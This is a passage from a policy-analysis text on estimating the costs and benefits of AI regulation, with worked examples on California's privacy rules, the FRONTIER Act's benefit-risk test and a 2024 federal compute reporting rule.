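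The broadcaster GPB reported that commercial planes and helicopters came close to each other near the airport 15,214 times from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Pilots filed about 18 reports of close calls a year through one safety program. An automated FAA system generated 874 reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classified none as near collisions.

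The FAA mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an article on the board's findings. This made it hard to see that the route itself was dangerous. An NTSB investigator said managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

Homendy said there is evidence that the airport's control tower staff used the reports to identify a hotspot where the collision later happened. They proposed changes to the helicopter charts but met resistance within the FAA. The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts only about six weeks after the crash, which suggests that it could have acted earlier. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, but the staff's warnings suggest that it could have been recognized before the crash.

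Elsewhere, a helicopter operator changed its procedures when it learned from the same kind of data that its aircraft were setting off collision warnings on airliners approaching the airport. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. Airlines and helicopter operators could then look for dangerous patterns themselves instead of relying on the FAA.

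## Counting the costs, including AI benefits that a rule delays

A break-even threshold is only as accurate as the cost estimate behind it. Paperwork is the easiest cost of an AI rule to estimate, but delaying a widely used product by a few months can cost far more.

### Staff hours and audits

Analysts usually estimate compliance costs with a simple multiplication:

compliance cost = companies × (hours per company × hourly cost + outside fees)

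Suppose a rule makes each of ten AI developers spend an extra 20,000 hours a year on safety tests and reports, at $150 an hour, and pay an outside auditor $2 million. Each developer spends $5 million a year, for a total of $50 million. Fines are transfers, so they don't count as a cost to society.

Estimates of paperwork hours are often little more than guesses. The Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018, and 76 did not convert hours into dollars. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors ran in both directions, analysts can't correct for them by adding a standard margin.

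### California's assessment

California has published one of the most detailed US cost estimates for rules that touch on AI. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed requiring businesses that handle personal information to audit their cybersecurity, assess privacy risks, and let people opt out of some automated decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the package would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. The breakdown, in millions of dollars, comes from the agency's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024).

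| Part of the package | First-year cost | Later yearly cost | Benefit with a money value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to existing privacy rules | 369 | None estimated | None |
| Cybersecurity audits | About 2,000 | 308 to 615 | Less cybercrime, jointly with risk assessments |
| Risk assessments | 207 | 31 to 62 | Less cybercrime, jointly with audits |
| Automated decisions | 835 | 125 to 250 | None |

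Behnke and colleagues assumed that a risk assessment would take 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. They didn't know how many businesses would need one, so they averaged the costs of three scenarios, in which a quarter, half and all of them did.

In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules, cutting their ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The part on automated decisions shrank most. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports savings of 83 percent for that part and 64 percent in the first-year cost of the whole package. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026.

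The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* (August 2025) estimates benefits of $282 billion over ten years, or 58 times the cost. All of that is avoided cybercrime, which the agency attributes to the audits and risk assessments. Behnke and colleagues had no data for valuing the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, such as less discrimination. The $282 billion is therefore not evidence that those rules, the part of the package closest to AI, are worth their cost.

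It is also a weak estimate of avoided cybercrime. The 2024 version had three steps:

1. Take the losses that Californians reported to the FBI from seven kinds of cybercrime, and project them forward to $105.2 billion in 2036.
2. Multiply by five, because only about 20 percent of one ransomware group's victims had reported the crime.
3. Assume that the rules prevent 12.6 percent of the losses. In an IBM survey, data breaches cost that much more than average at organizations that largely ignored security rules.

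The result for 2036 is

$105.2 billion × 5 × 0.126 = $66.3 billion

The first two steps imply total losses of $526 billion in 2036, more than a tenth of California's current yearly output. The figure is this high partly because of an error in the growth rate. Behnke and colleagues divided total past growth by the number of years and evidently compounded the result, since their projected benefits rise by about half every year. For example, if losses grew fivefold in seven years, the true compound rate would be 26 percent a year. This method would give 57 percent, which compounds to 24-fold growth over the same period.

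If losses instead stayed at the level the agency projected for 2028, the ten-year benefit would be about $10 billion. That is still twice the cost, so the package may well be worthwhile, but the margin depends on the 12.6 percent figure. Companies that ignore security rules probably neglect security in other ways too, and an audit might not fix those problems.

Business groups thought the cost estimate was too low. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, published comments objecting that it covered audits, assessments and programming but left out lasting effects on operations and productivity. According to the comments, 30 percent higher pay rates would also add over $1 billion. Behnke and colleagues did model wider effects, including a first-year loss of 98,000 jobs, but these mostly result from the same compliance costs, so adding them to the $3.5 billion would count those costs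 twice.

### Applying California's figures to frontier AI

Rinehart, who wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, used the California figures as a lower bound for AI laws elsewhere. Colorado's AI law and a Connecticut proposal contained similar provisions. Rinehart calculated from the official inputs that, over ten years, risk assessments would cost $4 billion to $7 billion and the rules on automated decisions would cost $18 billion to $28 billion.

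These totals appear to be ten times too high. The official cost of the automated-decision rules is $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each of the next nine, or $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion in total before discounting. The agency's original estimate for the entire package was only $9.7 billion. Rinehart's preferred estimate, which assumes that every covered business must comply with both parts, is $39 billion to $61 billion. Dividing it by ten gives roughly $4 billion to $6 billion.

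Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. For a first risk assessment, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours and ChatGPT gave 90 to 250, compared with the official estimate of 120. Rinehart ran the same test on the Commerce Department's estimate for compute reporting. The answers suggest that the official hours may be too low, but nobody has compared the estimates with the hours companies actually spend.

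Even if accurate, California's figures would be of little use in estimating the cost of a rule for frontier AI developers. California's total is large because tens of thousands of businesses each pay a modest amount, at most about $65,000 initially for a typical one. A frontier rule might cover ten developers, each of which would pay millions for specialized tests. The final California rules are even less comparable because the agency removed the provisions on AI as such. California's experience does show how much a rule's scope affects its cost.

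### Leaks of sensitive reports

Reports to a government put many companies' secrets in one place. If a leak would cost developers $2 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected cost is $20 million a year. If rivals gain some of what the developers lose, that part is a transfer rather than a net cost. The lasting cost is that developers may invest less in research they can't keep secret.

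A leak can also increase the risk that the rule is meant to reduce. If it helped attackers steal a dangerous model, and so raised the chance of the reference catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost would be

0.01 × 0.001 × $100 billion = $1 million a year

A description of unfixed security flaws would be much more useful to someone who stole an agency's records than a figure for total computing power. The agency can therefore reduce the risk from theft by asking only for information it expects to use.

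### Slower releases

If a rule delays a product, the cost is

cost of delay = yearly benefit × years of delay × share never recovered

The yearly benefit includes only what the new product adds beyond existing ones. Suppose a new AI model would provide $20 billion a year in benefits, but people could get $16 billion of that from older models. The new model adds $4 billion a year, so a three-month delay costs at most $1 billion, or 20 times the $50 million compliance cost.

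Users will recover some of the delayed benefits later. A company that postpones a one-time project, such as replacing an old computer system, still gets most of the gain. Receiving $1 billion in benefits three months late costs only about $17 million at a 7 percent discount rate. But a patient who dies while waiting for a treatment recovers nothing. If users eventually recover 60 percent of the $1 billion, the delay costs about $400 million.

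The cost is higher if the delay also pushes back later models. Suppose each year's model adds another $4 billion in yearly benefits and each arrives three months late. The loss is then up to $1 billion a year, with a present value of about $8.5 billion over ten years at a 3 percent discount rate. Analysts should therefore find out whether a safety review can run alongside other work or developers have to wait for it.

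Delaying a model's release can leave other tail risks in place for longer. If the model would help defenders fix software flaws and lower the yearly chance of the reference catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a three-month delay gives up $25 million in expected benefits. If it would help doctors prevent 1,000 deaths a year, the same delay would mean 250 more deaths, valued at $2.5 billion. Giving hospitals and security teams early access could preserve much of the benefit during the delay. The delay also postpones any harm the model would do, which counts as a benefit of the rule.

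### Weaker competition

A compliance cost of $5 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion a year, but 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. Some small developers may leave the market or never enter it, and the remaining ones can then charge more.

Most of a price increase is a transfer from users to developers. If prices rise by 2 percent in a $50 billion market and use falls by 2 percent, users pay nearly $1 billion more. The loss to society is only the value of the use that people give up, minus what it would have cost to provide:

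1/2 × 0.02 × 0.02 × $50 billion = $10 million

The products that missing competitors would have invented may be worth much more, but analysts cannot reliably estimate their value. Exempting small developers reduces the problem but leaves some risk uncovered.

If the rule delays one model a year, the costs in these examples add up to about $480 million: $50 million for compliance, $20 million for leaks, $400 million for delay and $10 million for weaker competition. To break even, the rule would have to lower the yearly chance of the reference catastrophe by 0.48 percentage points, nearly half of a 1 percent baseline.

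### Work that moves to less careful developers

A countervailing risk can cancel a safety rule's main benefit. Suppose the developers that a rule covers create a 0.8 percent yearly chance of the reference catastrophe, and the rule makes their work 10 percent safer. If no work moves elsewhere, the chance falls to 0.72 percent. But if 5 percent of the work moves to developers who are three times as dangerous, the total is

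(0.95 × 0.72) + (0.05 × 0.8 × 3) = 0.804 percent

which is slightly worse than having no rule. If the other developers were only as dangerous as the covered ones had been before the rule, the total would be 0.724 percent and most of the benefit would remain. The analyst therefore needs to know how careful the other developers are as well as how much work would move to them.

Nobody has good data on either number for frontier AI. California's agency acknowledged that its rules might send some business out of state but did not estimate how much. A country can discourage relocation by applying its rule to everyone who sells there, wherever they train their models, but foreign developers could still gain customers in other countries.

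### When slower adoption is worth its cost

Delay also has a benefit if society learns about the danger in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modeled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, in which case some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

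A sector should switch when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman start with values of 20, 5 and 50 percent, which multiply to 0.5 percent a year.

Suppose a sector produces $100 billion a year with the old technology and would produce $150 billion with the new one. In a disaster, the new technology would do damage worth twice its output. With a 4 percent discount rate and growth of 2 percent for the old technology and 2.6 percent for the new, being stuck with the new technology after a disaster would cost about $15.7 trillion in present value. If the chance of that is 0.5 percent a year, the expected annual loss is $79 billion, which exceeds the $50 billion annual gain from switching, so the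 sector should wait. If μ fell to 5 percent, the expected loss would be about $20 billion and the sector should switch.

In their main example, the two technologies start out equally productive and the damage ranges from one to five times output. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have adopted the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
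|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Faster growth in a technology's capabilities eventually calls for slower adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. High growth also makes future gains so large that a short delay matters less. Companies would adopt the technology sooner than is best for society because they bear only part of the damage, which gives the government a reason to intervene.

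The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Under that assumption, waiting reduces output without slowing learning. Acemoglu and Lensman made the assumption partly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that people might learn more by using the technology early. They also note that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

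The strongest reply comes from Gans (2024), who assumes that people learn about a technology's harms by using it. Faster adoption can then be right, provided it is reversible. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) summarize this argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and propose a compromise in which the regulator can require a trial with a limited number of users before deciding on a full release. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as such a trial.

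In their model, the chance that a trial produces useful information is

(test users ÷ users needed for certainty)^α

where α is less than 1, so even a small trial can be informative. If α is 0.5 and certainty takes a million users, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 percent chance of success and one with 250,000 has a 50 percent chance.

Gans's reply is persuasive for harms such as fraud, which show up in ordinary use and largely stop if the developer withdraws the model. It is weaker for catastrophes, because a year of use without one provides little evidence about a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and nobody can withdraw a stolen copy of the model. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm to others is proportional to the number of users, but a single malicious user might be enough to start an epidemic. A trial is safer if the developer vets the users and gives them specific dangers to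 test for.

### The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test

A bill in Congress would have the benefits of individual AI models compared directly with their risks. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23 with five cosponsors. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, about three times as many as 10,000 chips would perform in the earlier 90-day example.

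Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards are enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model:

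- gives help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- or evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity, information publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Valued at $10 million each, 50 deaths come to $500 million, so the definition covers events 1/200 the size of the reference catastrophe.

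The test compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, whereas impact analysis compares the changes that each option would make. Suppose a model provides $20 billion a year in benefits and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the reference catastrophe. The table shows the results for this model with different safeguards, in millions of dollars a year.

| Safeguards | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Cost of safeguards | Benefits minus loss and cost |
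|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1,000 | 0 | 19,000 |
| Basic | 0.5% | 500 | 50 | 19,450 |
| Strong | 0.4% | 400 | 250 | 19,350 |

The model passes the bill's test in every row. Without safeguards, it would still pass until the yearly chance of catastrophe reached 20 percent. An impact analysis would support the basic safeguards, which cost $50 million and prevent $500 million in expected losses. It would not support the strong ones, which cost another $200 million and prevent only another $100 million. A test that compares only totals can therefore allow a very useful model to be released without cheap precautions.

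The bill also defines the risk to exclude some help that people could get elsewhere, but it sets no similar limit on benefits. If older models could provide $16 billion of the $20 billion in benefits, the new model adds only $4 billion, and counting the full $20 billion makes the test easier to pass.

Drug regulators also ask whether benefits outweigh risks, which is a fair argument for the test. But patients generally receive a drug's benefits and bear most of its risks, while an AI catastrophe could kill people who never used the model. The test makes most sense as a minimum standard, because a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits should not be on the market. The bill tells the Commerce Department to write minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, and the department could include a comparison of safeguards in them.

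An impact analysis of the bill would also have to consider the state rules it replaces. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The analyst would count any duplicate paperwork avoided as a saving and any loss of stronger state protections as a countervailing risk.

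The bill has not become law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of a September 17 report (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By October 1, efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

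## A worked analysis of a compute reporting rule

The Commerce Department proposed a compute reporting rule in September 2024 and estimated its paperwork burden, but did not put a dollar value on its benefits. An analyst can still work out how much risk the rule would have to remove to be worth its cost. The analysis needs a fuller estimate of the costs and a new baseline, because New York, the European Union and the White House have since begun to ask AI developers for safety information.

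### The 2024 proposal

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also enforces export controls, published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have had to email the bureau if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

- training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second.

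The two thresholds fit together. If a cluster at the limit runs at 40 percent of its peak, it reaches 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covers hardware that could complete a reportable training run in a month, even if the owner only rents it out.

After each notice, the bureau would have asked the company about four topics: its training plans and how it protects them from attack, who holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how securely, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and any other safety or national security concerns. Earlier surveys of defense suppliers each covered a single point in time, but this one would have continued indefinitely, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out, and its questions could have changed over time.

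Commerce estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the reporting thresholds, all of them large. Commerce labeled the rule "significant", but the cost of 5,000 hours of paperwork is far below the $100 million threshold for a full impact analysis. The proposal describes the rule's benefits but does not quantify them.

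### Objections from industry

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, divided the 5,000 hours by 15 companies and got 333 hours each. It called this a vast underestimate but did not offer its own estimate. CCIA is probably right, because 333 hours comes to about two weeks of one employee's time each quarter to describe a company's training plans, security and test results.

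It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions, instead of the proposed 30. It also wanted a more secure channel than email, an explicit exemption from public records requests, and a clearer definition of a training run. The definition could determine whether a developer has to report. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 5 × 10^25 to refine it, the total is above the threshold, but the developer might argue that these were two separate runs, each below it.

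The Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology think tank, accepted that the data would help the government understand the industry. But in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, it objected that computing power is a poor measure of risk and could miss capable models that use less of it. It preferred performance thresholds. This is a fair criticism of compute as a measure of danger, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so only something like planned compute can trigger a report before training starts. An agency could use both, requiring early reports based on planned compute and then using test results to choose which developers to question further.

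The center also worried about open-source projects, where it may be unclear who owns the model. That is less of a problem at a threshold as high as 10^26 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Few volunteer groups could pay for that, and a company that can will usually know who owns the model.

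Commerce seems never to have finalized the rule or formally withdrawn it after President Trump revoked the underlying executive order. FR Tracker (2024), a site that follows federal rules, still lists it as a proposal.

### The baseline in December 2026

If Commerce revived the rule now, its benefits would be smaller than in 2024, because governments already receive some of the same information. The most detailed US requirements are in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it adds refinement to the original training, so developers can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work. Large developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million, must:

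- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they secure unreleased weights;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model;
- send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

All developers of such models, large or small, must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which also describes similar laws in California and Illinois. Since January 2026, California's law has required developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 15 days. The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027.

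The state laws might not last. The Hoover Institution describes a December 2025 executive order that seeks to preempt state AI regulation, and the FRONTIER Act would replace parts of the state laws. If either succeeded, a federal reporting rule would add more, because fewer state requirements would remain.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act goes further on advance notice, requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold. But American officials may never see that notice. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI explains that the act defines such incidents for AI systems but not for the models inside them, so it is unclear what developers have to report.

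Federal review of new models is officially voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It told agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Developers whose models meet the test's threshold can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

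The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the order does not publicly define a covered model, and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

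The baseline depends on how voluntary the review is in practice. Ten days after the order, Commerce applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the program is voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but the events suggest that the largest developers will usually cooperate. Even before the order, five of them had submitted models for federal security testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

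In September, six companies also signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with no date set for the auditors to finish their work. None of the published deadlines is for reporting to the government.

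| Information | Who already gets it | What the 2024 proposal would add |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | The EU, above 10^25 operations | Notice to US officials up to six months ahead |
| Size of computing clusters | Nobody under New York's act or the federal order | Quarterly reports |
| Results of safety tests | The public, in summary; federal testers, for some models before release | Detailed answers, possibly during training |
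| Security of model weights | The public, in general terms | Confidential answers to specific questions |
| Safety incidents | New York, California and the EU | Little |

The proposal's main contribution would be earlier notice. Federal review begins only when a model is nearly ready for release, and it focuses on cyber abilities, so it might miss a biological danger. Our working assumption is that existing arrangements would reveal half of the dangers that compute reports could reveal.

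### How many companies the rule would cover

The 2024 count of zero to 15 companies is out of date. Commerce noted then that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but New York now uses the same threshold to define a frontier developer. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading US developers, and says that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing frontier models. Adding xAI, which signed the September accord, brings the number of likely respondents to seven.

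Companies that own large clusters but don't train frontier models would add to the count. The cluster threshold also gets easier to reach as chips improve. Reaching it takes 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations a second, but only 20,000 chips that are five times as fast. A total of 10 to 25 companies seems reasonable. At 333 hours each, even 25 companies would spend only about 8,300 hours a year, so the hours per company matter more than the number of companies. The analysis below uses Commerce's upper figure of 15.

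### Is preventing a catastrophe the target benefit?

The proposal's stated purpose is national defense. Commerce wanted to know whether US models would be available to defense manufacturers, work reliably and withstand cyberattacks. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries or terrorists who might use such models to develop weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes limiting misuse as essential to national defense.

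Preventing terrorists from using a model to start an epidemic would fall within this purpose, because the Defense Production Act, which gives Commerce its authority here, counts homeland security as part of national defense. Accidental disasters are harder to classify. Commerce planned to ask about tests for self-replication, and its definition of a dangerous model includes one that can evade human control. But it wanted this information mainly to help the defense industry, so preventing a purely civilian accident is better classed as a co-benefit.

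Classifying benefits as target benefits or co-benefits does not change the total. If 70 percent of the reduction in catastrophe risk came from preventing misuse, that part would be the target benefit and the other 30 percent would be the co-benefit.

### Which other effects survive the double-counting test

Better protection of model weights is the most plausible of the other gains. Answering detailed questions may lead a company to fix weaknesses it would otherwise ignore, although the rule would not require those fixes. But much of the harm from a stolen model is the chance that the thief causes a catastrophe, which the analyst has already counted. The analyst can count only avoiding the remaining harm, mainly the developer's commercial loss, as a separate benefit. New York's act already makes large developers publish their security practices, so part of this gain belongs in the baseline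 too.

Export enforcement adds less to the reporting rule's benefits than it would have in early 2025. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* discusses the proposed reporting rule alongside the bureau's export controls. In January 2025 the bureau issued a rule on exporting the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains, and the reports would have shown which models it covered. But the bureau later decided to rescind the export rule and told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule*.

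Controls on chip exports remain, but smugglers are unlikely to report their clusters. Reports could also help officials decide when to restrict a particular model, as they did in June. That would lower the chance of catastrophe, a benefit already on the list.

Energy planning mostly fails the test, because the owner of a large cluster has to arrange its power supply with a utility long before switching it on. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts if each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling. Reports on clusters could in principle still help officials predict electricity demand, but the act's confidentiality rules would make it hard to share the reports with grid planners.

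| Effect | Category | Does it count separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer catastrophes from misuse | Target benefit | Yes, where existing reviews would miss the danger |
| Better planning for defense | Target benefit | Yes |
| Fewer catastrophic accidents | Co-benefit | Yes, where existing reviews would miss the danger |
| Safer model weights | Co-benefit | Only the commercial losses avoided |
| Export enforcement | Co-benefit | Only violations that officials would otherwise miss |
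| Energy planning | Co-benefit | Mostly no |
| Data for later rules | Co-benefit | Yes, if the analyst names the later decision |
| Leaks and mistaken interventions | Countervailing risks | Yes |
| Faster development of risky models | Countervailing risk | Yes |

The last row concerns Commerce's stated plan to use the reports partly to decide whether to stimulate the development of powerful models. Stimulating development might strengthen national defense, but it could also make dangerous abilities arrive sooner.

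### Costs the proposal left out

At an assumed $150 an hour, 5,000 hours cost $750,000 a year. This leaves out the officials who would read the reports, and without them the rule would have almost no benefit. It also leaves out leaks and mistaken interventions. A fuller estimate might include:

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' time | 10 times the official hours | 7.5 |
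| Government staff | 40 people at $250,000 each | 10 |
| Leaks | 0.1% chance of a $2 billion loss | 2 |
| Mistaken interventions | 1% chance of a $200 million loss | 2 |
| Total | | 21.5 |

These inputs are illustrative, but most of the total would remain even if Commerce's estimate of the hours were exactly right. The agency can control the chance of a leak fairly cheaply, for example by providing the secure channel CCIA requested. The fees New York will charge large developers to fund its program are transfers, not an extra cost.

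A third estimate multiplies the official cost by 100, to $75 million a year. If all of that were spent on staff time, each of 15 companies would need about 17 full-time employees for the reports. That seems high for answering questions, but it could happen if the questions led companies to run many extra tests.

### The break-even calculation

For the reference catastrophe, the official cost gives a break-even probability of

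$750,000 ÷ $100 billion = 0.0000075

or 0.00075 percentage points a year. The rule would have to prevent one such catastrophe every 133,000 years or so. To avoid relying on one large disaster, the table also includes a $1 billion event, about the smallest loss of property that New York's act treats as catastrophic.

| Cost estimate | Yearly cost | Break-even cut, reference catastrophe | Break-even cut, $1 billion event |
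|---|---|---|---|
| Official hours | $750,000 | 0.00075 points | 0.075 points |
| Fuller estimate | $21.5 million | 0.0215 points | 2.15 points |
| 100 times the official cost | $75 million | 0.075 points | 7.5 points |

The next step is to ask how large a cut the rule could achieve. In the earlier value-of-information example, reports removed 5 percent of the risk. If existing arrangements would already reveal half of the dangers, the share falls to 2.5 percent. Dividing each break-even cut by 2.5 percent gives the baseline risk at which the rule breaks even:

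| Cost estimate | Baseline needed, reference catastrophe | Baseline needed, $1 billion event |
|---|---|---|
| Official hours | 0.03% a year | 3% a year |
| Fuller estimate | 0.86% a year | 86% a year |
| 100 times the official cost | 3% a year | Three events a year |

At the official cost, the rule appears worthwhile even to a skeptic who puts the yearly chance of the reference catastrophe at 1 in 2,000, provided the 2.5 percent figure is right. At the fuller cost estimate, the answer depends on whether the yearly risk is closer to 0.1 percent or 1 percent, and nobody can tell which. At 100 times the official cost, the rule is worthwhile only if the baseline risk is higher than most forecasters would accept.

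For comparison, central forecasts of the annual chance of a deliberate or accidental epidemic with stronger AI ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 percent. An analyst can't use these forecasts directly. Many of those epidemics would kill far more than 10,000 people, so preventing one would be worth more. But the forecasts also include epidemics caused by attackers who never use a frontier model, and a compute report would do little to stop them.

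The rule could also prevent disasters of both sizes, in which case the analyst adds their expected losses. With a 0.1 percent chance of the reference catastrophe and a 5 percent chance of a separate $1 billion event, the expected loss is $150 million a year. Reducing that loss by 2.5 percent is worth $3.75 million a year, which is enough to cover the official cost five times but less than a fifth of the fuller cost.

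The 2.5 percent figure is at least as uncertain as the baseline, and it would be close to zero if officials had no power to act on the reports. The export controls in June 2026 showed that the government can restrict a finished model quickly, but not that it would do so for good reasons or that it could act during training.

### A higher threshold, annual reports or no rule

The less frequent reports that CCIA requested would more often arrive too late for officials to get answers to their questions before training ends. Suppose a developer decides on a training run two months before it starts, and the run lasts three months. Training then ends five months after the decision. If answers take 30 days, a report date has to fall within four months of the decision for them to arrive in time, and if they take 60 days, it has to fall within three months.

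| Schedule | Answers in time, 30 days allowed | Answers in time, 60 days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 100% | 100% |
| Twice a year | 67% | 50% |
| Once a year | 33% | 25% |

In this example, allowing 60 days for quarterly reports would not reduce the benefit, so Commerce could probably have accepted that request. Moving to annual reports would reduce the benefit by two thirds.

A higher threshold saves money by reducing the number of companies that must report. Suppose that raising it to 10^27 operations, with a matching increase for clusters, left five companies reporting but still covered three quarters as much of the danger. In the table below, the time companies spend falls in proportion to the number of reports. Under the fuller estimate, both alternatives also halve the government's staff, mistaken interventions fall in proportion to the benefits, and the expected cost of leaks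 stays the same. The figures are net benefits for the reference catastrophe alone, in millions of dollars a year.

| Option | 1% baseline, official cost | 1% baseline, fuller cost | 0.1% baseline, official cost | 0.1% baseline, fuller cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 24.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 | −19.0 |
| Threshold of 10^27 | 18.5 | 7.8 | 1.6 | −9.1 |
| Annual reports | 8.1 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −8.7 |
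| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original proposal is best if its official cost is right. Under the fuller cost estimate, the higher threshold is better at a 1 percent baseline, and having no rule is best at 0.1 percent. Annual reports are not the best choice in any of these cases.

The case for a higher threshold depends on it still covering most of the danger. If it covered less than about 57 percent of the danger that the original threshold covers, the original would be better even on the fuller estimate. The Center for Data Innovation's point about efficient models suggests that this share could fall over time.

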